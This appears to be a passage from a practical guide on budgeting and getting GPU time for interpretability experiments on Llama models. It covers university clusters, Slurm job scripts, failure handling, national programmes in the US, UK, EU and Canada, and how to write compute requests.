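| Job | Request | Units per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 CPUs, 10 GB slice | 6 |
| Llama 8B | 4 CPUs, 40 GB slice | 12 |
| Llama 70B | 8 CPUs, 32 GB of memory, two full GPUs | 40 |
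| Llama 70B with more memory | 8 CPUs, 160 GB of memory, two full GPUs | 72 |

The last row is the safer choice for a first run, because some software reads all the weights into ordinary memory before moving them to the GPUs. The sweep runs on two GPUs for 80 hours, so it would use 5,760 units, or about 2% of the free allowance. Those units would cost about $29 to buy, but NJIT's minimum purchase is 50,000 units for $250. The whole project, at 570 GPU-hours, would use about 20,500 units.

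The free allowance doesn't guarantee that GPUs will be available. One A100 with four CPUs uses 20 units an hour, so the allowance of 300,000 units covers 15,000 GPU-hours. NJIT's 100 A100s provide 876,000 GPU-hours a year, and 59 groups that used their full allowance this way would exceed that. PIs who need more units can apply for up to 5 million with a short proposal. Unused units expire at the end of the fiscal year.

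### Which GPUs academics can use

There is little recent survey evidence on academics' access to GPUs. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) still relied on a survey from April 2024. For that survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what GPUs they could use for a single experiment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPUs, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One respondent's college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

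Four A100s would finish the sweep in 40 hours, but many respondents had cards with less memory. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 with 24 GB, the A6000 with 48 GB and the A100 with 80 GB. Llama 70B at 16 bits doesn't fit on four RTX 3090s, which have 96 GB in total. The percentages are rough because the survey was small and the researchers found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels.

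Newer studies measure the computing researchers used, which may differ from what was available to them. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, and extracted data from thousands of papers. The most common range was one to four GPUs, and the most common GPU model was the A100. In 46% of the 140 papers they could compare, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

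The most recent figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave usable figures, 36% reported one or two GPUs and 12% reported nine or more, so about half reported between three and eight. A100s had been the most common type since 2023 and were still more common than H100s in 2025. The papers include work from companies, which tended to report more powerful hardware, so typical academic access is probably somewhat worse.

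University clusters remain important even in countries with large national machines. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a UK survey by the consultancy Technopolis in which almost half of users did their computing on local or private clusters. Technopolis thinks the sample over-represents users of national machines, so the true share may be higher. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that university clusters relied mainly on A100s in 2024, with older V100s still in use.

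Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents from universities and companies had fewer than eight GPUs, and 15 of the 229 respondents had access to 86% of the GPUs reported. An earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that academics and industry researchers reported similar hardware use, but academics' needs more often grew faster than their access.

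### Splitting the sweep into jobs

A single job would need two GPUs for 80 hours, which is longer than NJIT's 72-hour limit, and a crash near the end could lose all the results. Twenty jobs of about four hours each are safer and easier to schedule. Llama 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so one job can patch all the heads in four layers at all 20 positions. Each job then covers 5,120 sites and takes about 2.8 seconds per site to run all 200 pairs of prompts.

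A Slurm job array submits all 20 jobs with one script. The account and GPU names differ between clusters, but the script would look something like this:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --account=supervisor_id
#SBATCH --partition=gpu
#SBATCH --nodes=1
#SBATCH --gres=gpu:a100:2
#SBATCH --cpus-per-task=8
#SBATCH --mem=160G
#SBATCH --time=05:00:00
#SBATCH --array=0-19%4

export HF_HOME=/project/shared/models
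export HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1
python sweep.py --part $SLURM_ARRAY_TASK_ID
```

The array line numbers the jobs from 0 to 19 and limits them to four at a time. `sweep.py` stands for the researcher's own program, which uses the job number to choose each job's four layers. If the program skips the layers before each patch, jobs with late layers will finish sooner, so each job should include a mix of early and late layers.

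The five-hour limit leaves time for loading the model and for small errors in the estimate. It won't be enough if the software uses only one of the two GPUs at a time, because each job would then take about eight hours. The researcher can check for this by timing a few hundred sites on the real model before submitting the full array.

Each job should save its results preferably after every layer, and at least when it finishes. Each layer takes about an hour to run. The program can write a layer's scores to a temporary file and rename the file once it is complete. If a restarted job skips the layers that have a finished file, it loses at most about an hour of work. This also makes NJIT's low-priority queue practical, where jobs use no service units but the scheduler can stop them to make room for other jobs.

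Storing the scores for the right and wrong answers for every site and prompt pair takes only about 160 MB in total. The activations to be copied don't need permanent storage, because each job can recompute them in a few seconds.

The weights should be in one shared folder that every job can read, because separate copies for 20 jobs would take 2.8 TB. At the City University of New York (CUNY), compute nodes cannot read the main user and project storage, so the weights have to be in an area called scratch. Many clusters delete old files from scratch, so users should copy results elsewhere soon after each job.

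A small model is the best first test of the whole procedure. Running GPT-2 Small on a 10 GB slice will reveal most errors in the script, the file paths and the restart code. Running Llama 8B then tests the code on the same model family as the 70B model. NJIT has a free debugging queue with an eight-hour limit. Slices can't replace the two full GPUs for the 70B model, since NJIT warns that one job cannot use several slices.

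### When a job fails or does not start

A job can run for hours before it fills the GPU's memory and stops with the message "CUDA out of memory". If memory use rose steadily, the program is probably keeping results on the GPU that it should have moved to ordinary memory, or saving data for unneeded gradients. A sudden jump suggests an unusually long prompt. The key–value cache also grows during generation, so a steering test with short responses can miss the problem. Running the longest prompts first, at the maximum response length, makes the error appear within minutes. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for the largest batch that fits by doubling the batch size until memory ran out. A somewhat smaller batch is safer for a long run.

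If a job stops without a Python error and Slurm lists it as `OUT_OF_MEMORY`, it ran out of system RAM, not GPU memory. NJIT allocates 4 GB per CPU by default, so a job with eight CPUs gets 32 GB unless the script requests more.

A full storage quota usually produces the message "Disk quota exceeded", but sometimes the only sign is an incomplete file that won't open later. A common cause is model libraries saving downloads in the user's home folder, which often has a small quota. The `HF_HOME` line in the script makes Hugging Face's library use the shared folder instead. A complete Llama repository can also include a second copy of the weights in another format, which researchers can delete. Manitoba's default project storage of 5 to 40 TB per group is more than enough for this sweep, but a small home folder might not hold even Llama 8B.

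Compute nodes on many clusters have no internet access. A job that tries to download a model there either stops with a connection error or uses up allocated compute time until the attempt times out. Researchers should download the model and data beforehand from a login node or file transfer node. The `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` line makes the library use only local files, so a missing file causes an immediate error. If a steering experiment pays an outside company to score responses, the job can save the responses for the researcher to score later from a connected machine, or a judge model can run on the cluster itself.

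A job that needs several GPUs can wait for days. One respondent to the 2024 survey reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. Slurm marks a waiting job as pending and gives a reason. "Resources" means the job is waiting for free GPUs, "Priority" means other jobs are ahead of it, and a reason that mentions a limit means the user or group already has as many GPUs as the rules allow.

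The job also needs to be in the right queue. The University of Pittsburgh's *GPU Cluster* lists one A100 queue that requires at least eight GPUs across two nodes and another for GPUs within a single machine. A two-GPU job belongs in the second, with an extra line in the job script to request 80 GB cards.

If the wait is still too long, the researcher can run the first search on a 4-bit version of Llama 70B, which needs only one GPU, and save the two-GPU jobs for the final checks. The researcher may also be able to use another university's GPUs. In India, Cochin University of Science and Technology lets researchers from other institutions pay to use its 24 A100s, according to Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*.

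## National computing programmes and who can use them

Researchers whose university has no suitable GPUs, or only very long queues, can apply to a national programme for computing time. These programmes are free for academics, but they mostly serve people who work in the country that funds the machines. A project of 570 GPU-hours, like the one budgeted earlier, is small for them. The difficulty is often finding an application route that is open at the right time, accepts research on how language models work, and makes awards this small.

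Programmes also count time in different units. Some use node-hours, where one node-hour on a machine with four GPUs is four GPU-hours. The 570 GPU-hours then come to about 143 node-hours if all four GPUs stay busy, or 285 if a job uses two GPUs and leaves the other two idle. Canada uses reference GPU units (RGUs), which count a faster GPU as more, and an RGU-year is one such unit for a year. Assuming that an H100 counts as 12.2 units, the project needs

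570 × 12.2 / 8,760 = 0.8 RGU-years

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table lists the main routes for university researchers in late 2026:

| Route | Who can apply | Award | Wait | The 570 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR start-up (US) | Researchers at US organisations | Capped amount on one machine, up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks | Fit if the cap allows |
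| NAIRR research (US) | Researchers at US organisations | Amount set by the proposal, 12 months | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks to set up | Fit |
| ACCESS (US) | US researchers, with or without a grant | Credits, in tiers | Depends on the tier | Depend on the machine's exchange rate |
| NERSC Exploratory (US) | Projects relevant to a Department of Energy programme | Up to 250 node-hours | Depends on the programme | 143 to 285 node-hours |
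| AIRR Gateway (UK) | Staff of UK organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, 3 months | About 1 month | 6% of the maximum |
| EuroHPC Development (EU) | Researchers in eligible countries | Varies by machine, 12 months | Up to 3 weeks | About 143 node-hours |
| EuroHPC AI for Science (EU) | Researchers in eligible countries | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours in 2025 | 1 month after a cut-off | Under 1% of the minimum |
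| Default access (Canada) | Canadian faculty and people they sponsor | No fixed amount | Only the job queue | 0.8 RGU-years |
| Yearly competition (Canada) | Canadian faculty | 25 RGU-years or more, 1 year | About 5 months | 3% of the minimum |

Much larger studies can also use the small routes. Robertson and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU-hours, the most of any steering study compared earlier. That would use 40% of one Gateway award in the UK, or about 5.6 RGU-years in Canada, well below the minimum for the competition.

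### The National AI Research Resource in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, coordinated by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the US programme best suited to interpretability research. It gives researchers time on machines at federally funded centres and access to some companies' services. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) includes work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust" in the first of the pilot's focus areas, so applicants don't have to argue that the subject is in scope.

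Everyone on a project has to work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Only a few of the machines require US citizenship, and companies may also qualify. Researchers have to make the products of the research openly available. This suits most interpretability projects, but a group that has made a steering vector to stop a model refusing harmful requests should decide what it is willing to release before it applies.

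Start-up requests are the quickest way to get access. Applicants fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and reviewers respond within two weeks, according to Dahan and colleagues. The award covers one machine for up to three months. The programme also caps the size of the award, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025), so researchers should check the cap for their chosen machine before planning to run the whole project on it. Even if 570 GPU-hours exceeds the cap, a start-up award should cover the timing tests needed to make a rough budget reliable.

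Research requests can be larger and last 12 months. Reviewers meet about once a month to consider proposals that arrive by the 15th. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a Department of Energy centre, says in *NAIRR Program* that applicants get a decision by the end of the same month, but Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for the decision and another one to three weeks to set up accounts. Planning for the longer wait is safer because a committee still has to match each approved project to a machine.

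The committee can also change the amount or the machine. For Llama 70B at 16 bits, the request should therefore say that the project needs at least two 80 GB GPUs that can work together. These are the main federally supported GPU machines that the programme listed in January:

| Machine and host | GPUs |
| --- | --- |
| Vista, Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 Grace Hopper chips |
| DeltaAI, National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 456 H100s |
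| Delta, National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 400 A100s and 400 A40s |
| Jetstream2, Indiana University | 360 A100s |
| Expanse, San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100s and 208 V100s |
| Bridges-2, Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100s and 264 V100s |
| Anvil, Purdue University | 80 H100s and 64 A100s |
| Lonestar6, Texas Advanced Computing Center | 48 A100s |

A Grace Hopper chip combines an H100-generation GPU with an Arm processor, so programs compiled for Intel or AMD processors need an Arm version. Most common Python packages have one, but less common ones may not.

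Each machine has its own unit for measuring usage. In an example for a university course, Dahan and colleagues count 3,000 hours on half of a Jetstream2 A100 as 96,000 units, or 32 units an hour. If a whole A100 uses twice as many, 570 GPU-hours would come to about 36,500 units. The same number of units could cover a very different amount of time on another machine, so a request should also give GPU-hours.

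The pilot also gives out credit for company services. In January, credit for Amazon's and Google's clouds and Nvidia's DGX Cloud was paused, but credit for Microsoft Azure and Voltage Park was still available. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to their models. Researchers can't use this access for patching, but in a steering study they could use it to have one of these models score the steered model's outputs.

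Lecturers who want to teach these methods can make a separate classroom request, provided that all the students are physically in the United States.

### From pilot to permanent service

NSF is trying to make NAIRR permanent. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single national portal, support users and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term service. The announcement, dated 1 September, covers the programme's operation and includes no commitment to more GPUs.

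Forms and web addresses will probably change during the move. The pilot's research call has no fixed closing date. ALCF says it will stay open until the pilot ends or the resources run out, so applicants may want to check that it is still open before writing a proposal.

The pilot programme has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024 but still has no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it formally.

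In August, NSF also announced a $100 million programme for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which states, universities, companies and charities would jointly provide computing. The hubs may eventually help researchers at smaller universities, but they may not be ready in time for a project that starts soon.

### ACCESS and the Department of Energy

ACCESS is NSF's general programme for research computing. It covers some of the same machines as NAIRR, and applicants don't need an existing grant. A researcher asks for credits, then exchanges them for time on a particular machine. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* lists three project types, from smallest to largest: Explore, Discover and Accelerate.

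A researcher can find the right tier by multiplying the chosen machine's exchange rate by 570 and comparing the result with each tier's limit. Explore is the natural tier to start with, because higher tiers require longer requests. ACCESS is open to all fields, so interpretability projects are eligible but get no priority. A project that NAIRR turns down could still get time on the same hardware through ACCESS.

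The Department of Energy's computing centres are less suitable for most interpretability research because they expect a link to the department's own work. NERSC, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, accepts new requests at any time. A manager from one of the department's Office of Science programmes judges each request partly by how well it fits that programme's mission. Only some programmes consider research that the department doesn't fund.

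A study of how a model identifies the indirect object in a sentence would probably have a weak case here. There would be a better case for studying why a model makes errors in physics or chemistry problems, or whether researchers can trust a model that helps run an experiment.

NERSC's smallest research award, Exploratory, provides up to 250 node-hours for trying out the machine or developing new code. Each GPU node on Perlmutter, NERSC's GPU machine, has four A100s. The project of 570 GPU-hours therefore fits within the award if it keeps all four GPUs busy (about 143 node-hours), but not if it reserves whole nodes and uses only two GPUs in each (285 node-hours). Most of these A100s have 40 GB of memory, so Llama 70B at 16 bits would occupy all four GPUs in a node and leave only about 20 GB for activations.

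NERSC supports only research intended for open publication, and it doesn't allow personally identifiable information. The ban on personal information might rule out experiments on real users' conversations with a chatbot, though it doesn't affect experiments on synthetic sentences.

Dahan and colleagues also point to Argonne's AI Testbed, which has machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. These use specialised AI processors instead of GPUs. PyTorch code that attaches hooks to a model may need a lot of rewriting to run on them, so these machines are a poor choice for a first patching experiment.

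### What is open in the United Kingdom

The UK's national programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). It had four routes during 2026, of which two remain open:

| Route | GPU-hours | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Open |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Open to small and medium-sized organisations |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | Closed on 16 January 2026 |
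| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Closed on 17 July 2026 |

University researchers should apply to Gateway. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, sets out the terms in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The applicant must lead a UK project and have a contract with their organisation that lasts longer than the project. Research software engineers can lead projects, but a PhD student without an employment contract will probably need a supervisor to lead theirs.

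The award lasts three months, which is ample for the example project, since that would take 285 hours, or about 12 days, of continuous running on two GPUs. Using all 10,000 GPU-hours would take four or five GPUs running continuously for the three months. Researchers who have used more than 90% of their hours can ask once for another 50%, for a maximum of 15,000 GPU-hours per project.

UKRI assigns computing time every two weeks and aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. A member of the delivery team does a light review and puts each application into one of three tiers. If there isn't enough time for everyone in a tier, UKRI chooses partly at random, and in the top tier it gives priority to applicants who haven't used AIRR before. UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications forward, but researchers can submit as many as they like, as long as each stands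 on its own.

Interpretability fits reasonably well, since the suggested topics include algorithms that can give clear explanations for their decisions, and the list is not exhaustive. Patching usually explains a model that already exists, so the applicant should explain how the work relates to that topic. Reviewers also ask how the project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. This is harder to explain for basic research on attention heads than for a project on detecting deception in deployed models.

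Companies and other non-academic organisations, including some AI safety groups, have to pay part of a project's costs themselves if they do feasibility studies, industrial research or experimental development. Universities are exempt from this requirement. For industrial research at a small organisation, the award can cover up to 70% of the total cost, so for every £70 of computing, the organisation has to spend at least £30 on other eligible costs, such as staff time for software development.

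In October, UKRI replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine, with its successor, Zenith, on the Gateway page. Applicants now choose between Zenith and Isambard-AI, in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips and is the easier choice for software written for Nvidia GPUs. AMD and Dell helped to build Zenith, so applicants who prefer it will need to check first that their interpretability library runs on AMD hardware.

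Rapid Access is meant for companies developing AI products that are not yet on the market. UKRI (2025) limits it to micro, small and medium-sized organisations registered in the UK, so a university group can't use it to double its award.

The two closed routes were also far too large for one patching study. UKRI (2025) expected Innovator applicants to have used a Gateway award first. UKRI's later *AI open access call* (2026) covered the Innovator's subject area and others, such as fusion energy and medical research, and asked each applicant to review up to five other applicants' proposals. The minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours was 88 times the example budget.

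The programme's main page, the UK government's *AI Research Resource*, now lists only Gateway and Rapid Access. Some other pages, including Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, still describe AI Open Access as a current option. A university group that needs 30,000 GPU-hours therefore currently has no open AIRR route. It would have to divide the work into separate Gateway projects or wait for another large call.

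### European access for science and for industry

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) funds supercomputers in several countries and allocates part of their computing time free of charge. According to its *FAQs*, only companies can use AI access for industrial innovation, while access for science is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and some companies.

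Several of the fastest routes are therefore closed to academics:

- Playground gives small companies and new industrial users access within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).
- Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.
- Large Scale is for companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*.

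An interpretability start-up could use Playground for the example project. In 2025, industrial users received fixed allocations of 5,000 GPU-hours, according to *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

The main AI route for academics is AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. It covers foundation models and large language models and doesn't require an existing grant. The operators of LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, say it is for research that relies on AI models as part of its workflow. A patching study relies on a model, but this wording suggests the route is meant for scientists who use AI to study something else. Interpretability researchers may want to ask a national support team whether their project qualifies.

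The larger obstacle is the size of the allocations, which range from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours in the same 2025 slides. On nodes with four GPUs, the minimum is 80,000 GPU-hours, about 140 times the example budget and 20 times what Robertson and colleagues used. This route makes sense for a research programme on many large models, or for a group that trains its own sparse autoencoders.

EuroHPC Development Access is closer in size. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* says it provides smaller allocations for development, debugging and optimisation, with applications due on the first day of every month. Applicants get a decision within three weeks, and awards last 12 months. EuroHPC JU decides how much time is available at each cut-off, depending on which machines take part.

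A group can reasonably use Development Access to write its patching code, measure speeds and run a pilot. It is less clear whether a complete study counts as development, and applicants should not present finished experiments as debugging. Benchmark Access is shorter, at three months, and is for measuring how software performs on a particular machine.

The dates matter because some routes open only twice a year:

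| Route | Last deadlines in 2026 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark and Development | First day of each month | Within 3 weeks |
| AI for Science | 30 October and 11 December | Within 1 month of the deadline |
| Regular | 4 September | Within 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | 19 October | Within 6 months |

Sources differ on how long an AI for Science award lasts. IT4Innovations lists six months, while June slides from EuroHPC JU (2026) list 12. According to the slides, EuroHPC grants these awards first come, first served, so early applicants may have an advantage. The terms of the particular call determine both how long an award lasts and how awards are allocated.

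EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* offers time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. LUMI has AMD GPUs. Leonardo has Nvidia A100s and MareNostrum 5 has Nvidia H100s, both in versions with 64 GB of memory instead of 80. Llama 70B's weights take up 140 GB, so a job that needs two GPUs at NJIT would need at least three on Leonardo or MareNostrum 5, and in practice probably a whole node of four.

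A project that needs more than a small development award but less than 80,000 GPU-hours may do better with a national programme. EuroHPC gives out only the EU's share of each machine, and host countries have their own share. IT4Innovations, for instance, runs separate grant calls. A researcher in the EU should therefore ask their national centre what it offers before applying to EuroHPC.

### Default access and the yearly competition in Canada

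Canada's system is the simplest for a small project because researchers can start without applying for a fixed amount of computing time. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs the national machines with regional partners. Faculty members at Canadian institutions can open an account and sponsor their students and staff. Anyone with an active account can submit GPU jobs to any of the general systems, and the jobs run when capacity is available.

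The Alliance calls this opportunistic use and doesn't guarantee any amount, but many groups without an award use 25 RGU-years or more, the minimum for its yearly competition (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). At 12.2 RGUs per H100, that is about two H100s running all year, or 18,000 GPU-hours, and the example project needs 3% of that.

Small jobs with short time limits start soonest, so the earlier plan to split the patching sweep into 20 four-hour jobs would work well if the group can tolerate some uncertainty about when the last one finishes. Keeping jobs in the queue regularly also helps.

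The choice of machine may affect the wait. These are the 2025 figures for GPU capacity and how much of it the Alliance promised to competition winners:

| Machine | GPU capacity (RGU-years) | Share promised to winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fir, Simon Fraser University | 7,808 | 68% |
| Rorqual, Calcul Québec | 3,953 | 81% |
| Nibi, University of Waterloo | 3,514 | 73% |
| Trillium, University of Toronto | 2,928 | 44% |
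| Narval, Calcul Québec | 1,272 | 101% |

On these figures, Trillium looked the most promising for users without an award, and Narval the least. The figures are only a rough guide, since award holders don't always use their full share and other users compete for whatever is left.

The competition gives higher priority for a year, but it is slow. Proposals for the round that starts in 2027 were due on 3 November 2026, according to the *Press Releases* of SHARCNET, a group of Ontario universities that share computing. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Resource Allocation Competition* reports that applicants in the previous round got their results in late March and could start in early April. A group that missed the November deadline will probably have to wait until spring 2028 for an award, though it can use default access until then.

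Successful applicants also rarely get everything they ask for. In 2025, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada gave out 31% of the GPU time applicants requested, up from 21% the year before. GPU capacity had roughly tripled, but requests had nearly doubled. The Alliance says that most applicants overestimate their GPU needs and advises them to use the machines first. The 31% figure therefore somewhat overstates the shortage, but a group that asks for exactly what it needs could still get much less.

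The competition has no rule limiting research subjects. Interpretability proposals would normally go to its committee for computer science and mathematics. The size of a GPU award depends partly on the research area.

### A circuit study on Trillium

Geng and colleagues ran the experiments for their study of misranked circuits, discussed earlier, on the H100 nodes of Trillium, one of these machines. Most of the researchers were at the University of Toronto, which hosts Trillium. They name the machine but don't mention an award.

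One part of the study applied four automatic search methods to 14 tasks, with 30 random seeds for each combination:

4 × 14 × 30 = 1,680 searches

Each search had a 30-minute limit, so together they took at most 840 hours. If each used one H100, that is at most 1.2 RGU-years. Even with four GPUs per search, the total would have been under 5 RGU-years, far below the competition's minimum. The researchers also scored about 2,400 altered circuits and tested whether restoring activations would correct the wrong rankings, with the same 30-minute limit per run.

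None of this work needed the memory of an H100, because the language models were GPT-2 Small and a four-layer model, and the other models were even smaller. The national machine was useful because it could run many short jobs at once, and default access in Canada also handles short jobs best. A study of Llama 70B would be a harder test, because each job would need two or more GPUs on the same node.

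### Teams in several countries and researchers without an institution

A team with members in several countries can't necessarily share one award. NAIRR requires every user to work through an organisation in the United States, so a co-author in Toronto or London could plan experiments and analyse results but not log in. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. It is often simplest for one member to run all the jobs under their own country's programme and share the saved scores, which take up little space.

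EuroHPC is the most open across borders. EuroHPC JU lists more than 40 countries whose researchers can use the EU's share of the machines it acquired before 2020, including Switzerland, Türkiye, Israel, Ukraine, Tunisia and the UK. A British university group that has exhausted Gateway may therefore be able to use these older machines.

Independent researchers, who are fairly common in interpretability, have fewer choices. The UK requires a contract with an organisation, NAIRR requires an eligible US organisation, and Canada requires a faculty sponsor. Independent researchers usually work with an academic who can lead the application and add them to the project, if the programme and the university allow it. Those without an academic partner can run experiments on the National Deep Inference Fabric if they are eligible for an account, or rent GPUs for a smaller version of the project. At the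 rental price used earlier, the Llama 8B version costs about $95.

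## Writing the compute request and using the award

A request for computing time has a different purpose from a grant proposal. Its reviewers mainly want to see that the hours follow from the experiments. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem, and they list grant-proposal language among the common mistakes. A NAIRR research request has at most three pages, in four parts:

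| Part | What a patching or steering study would include |
| --- | --- |
| Scientific goal | The claim, the planned tests, earlier work, a timetable, related funding and where the results will appear |
| Resources | Models, experiments, hours for each experiment, storage, and where each figure comes from |
| Support | Software, any help needed from staff, and restrictions on code or data |
| Team | Everyone's role, including students, and the largest jobs they have run on similar machines |

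The first part takes a little over a page and the second about a page.

ACCESS, the general US programme, requires more detail for larger requests. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, an Explore request needs little more than a summary and a CV, Discover adds a one-page description, and Accelerate needs three pages for a panel to review. Maximize, the tier for the largest projects, allows ten pages plus five for timings. In every tier, reviewers consider whether the methods suit the question, whether the experiments are necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the project will use the machine efficiently.

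A reviewer who knows the field may ask why the study needs 160 GPU-hours to patch every head at every position when attribution patching can estimate the same effects in seconds. The request should answer this in a sentence, for example by explaining that the study is looking for heads that the estimate misses.

A grant helps because ACCESS reviewers don't reassess science that a funder has already reviewed, though they do check that the computing fits the aims and size of the grant. If a project has no grant, reviewers judge its scientific merit themselves, so the request has to explain the science in more detail.

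### Benchmarking with a small award first

Researchers usually get a small award first, measure how long their experiments take, and then request the full amount. NAIRR's start-up awards are designed for this, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) recommends using one to prove that the code scales before making a large request. On ACCESS, researchers can start with Explore and move up a tier later.

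Michael and Middelkoop advise testing each method separately, at several sizes. Suppose that a researcher patches Llama 70B on two H100s and gets these invented timings:

| Sites patched | Total time |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 860 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,100 seconds |

The extra 800 sites took 2,240 seconds, or 2.8 seconds each. The other 300 seconds in each test were spent loading the model, which happens once per job. Someone who ran only the smaller test would divide 860 seconds by 200 sites, get 4.3 seconds per site, and request 245 GPU-hours when the sweep needs 160.

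It's best to run the benchmark on the machine named in the request. For smaller Maximize requests, ACCESS may accept timings from a machine with equivalent hardware. Patching speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU does arithmetic, while text generation speed depends mostly on how fast it reads its memory, so one conversion factor between two GPU models may not suit both tasks.

### A request for 570 GPU-hours

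The table turns the earlier budget into a request. It assumes 200 prompt pairs, and 200 responses of 300 tokens for each steering condition:

| Experiment on Llama 70B | Runs | Time per run on two H100s | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch every head at every position | 80 layers | 1 hour | 160 |
| Steer with one vector and four controls | 450 conditions | 2 minutes | 30 |
| Repeat both experiments after correcting errors | 1 full repeat | 95 hours | 190 |
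| Failed jobs and follow-up tests | Depends on the first results | | 190 |
| Total | | | 570 |

At 2.8 seconds per site, the 1,280 sites in one layer take almost exactly an hour.

The steering time needs its own measurement, because at the slower generation speed considered earlier the total would be 930 GPU-hours.

Reviewers are most likely to question the last two experiment rows, which make up two-thirds of the total. Writing only "multiplied by three for safety" would look arbitrary, so the applicant should explain what the extra time is for. An applicant who has already debugged the code on a start-up award could reasonably drop the last row and ask for 380 GPU-hours. NAIRR accepts requests for supplements, so the applicant can still ask for more time later.

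The request should estimate storage the same way. Llama 70B takes 140 GB, and Llama 8B, used for testing the code, takes 16 GB. Saving the residual stream and the head outputs for 200 prompts takes about 10 GB. The scores and responses take less than 1 GB, and the software might take 15 GB. The total is about 180 GB, or 320 GB if the download includes a second copy of the 70B weights, so a request for 400 GB would be easy to justify.

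One sentence can be enough to justify the choice of machine, such as "The model needs two 80 GB GPUs in one node." In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot asked applicants to name a preferred machine and an alternative. It also asked how the work divides into independent jobs and whether it could run on more than one machine. The work here divides into 20 patching jobs of about four hours each, which could run on different machines as long as each has suitable GPUs. ACCESS reviewers may move projects away from busy machines, and ACCESS advises flexible applicants to request a less busy one directly.

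### Weak and strong justifications

A weak justification for the patching sweep might look like this:

> We request 2,000 GPU-hours and 10 TB of storage for experiments on large language models. We based this request on similar projects in our group, which used several hundred GPU-hours each.

A stronger one lets the reviewer repeat the calculation:

> We will patch 5,120 heads at 20 positions in Llama 70B, using 200 prompt pairs. In a test of 1,000 sites on two of the requested machine's H100s, each site took 2.8 seconds, excluding loading. The full sweep therefore needs 102,400 sites × 2.8 seconds × 2 GPUs, or about 160 GPU-hours.

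Michael and Middelkoop give a real example of the first kind. The applicants asked for 18,000 node-hours with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The earlier projects they mentioned totaled at most 5,600 GPU-hours. They also requested 40 TB of storage for about 10 TB of datasets. Michael and Middelkoop object that the applicants don't explain how the earlier experiments resemble the new ones or connect their computing use to the request.

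One request they call excellent starts from a measurement that training a model once takes 500 A100 GPU-hours, then gives the number of training runs for each task. At that rate, 40 runs should take 20,000 GPU-hours, but the table lists 10,000 on one machine and 5,000 processor-hours on another. The numbers are consistent if each machine does half the runs and the second is twice as fast, but the reader has to work that out.

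Another excellent example gives a total of $1,335 for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. The correct total is $1,375. The ACCESS rubric for Maximize requests includes correct totals, so it is worth having a colleague redo the calculation before submitting.

### Why reviewers reject or reduce requests

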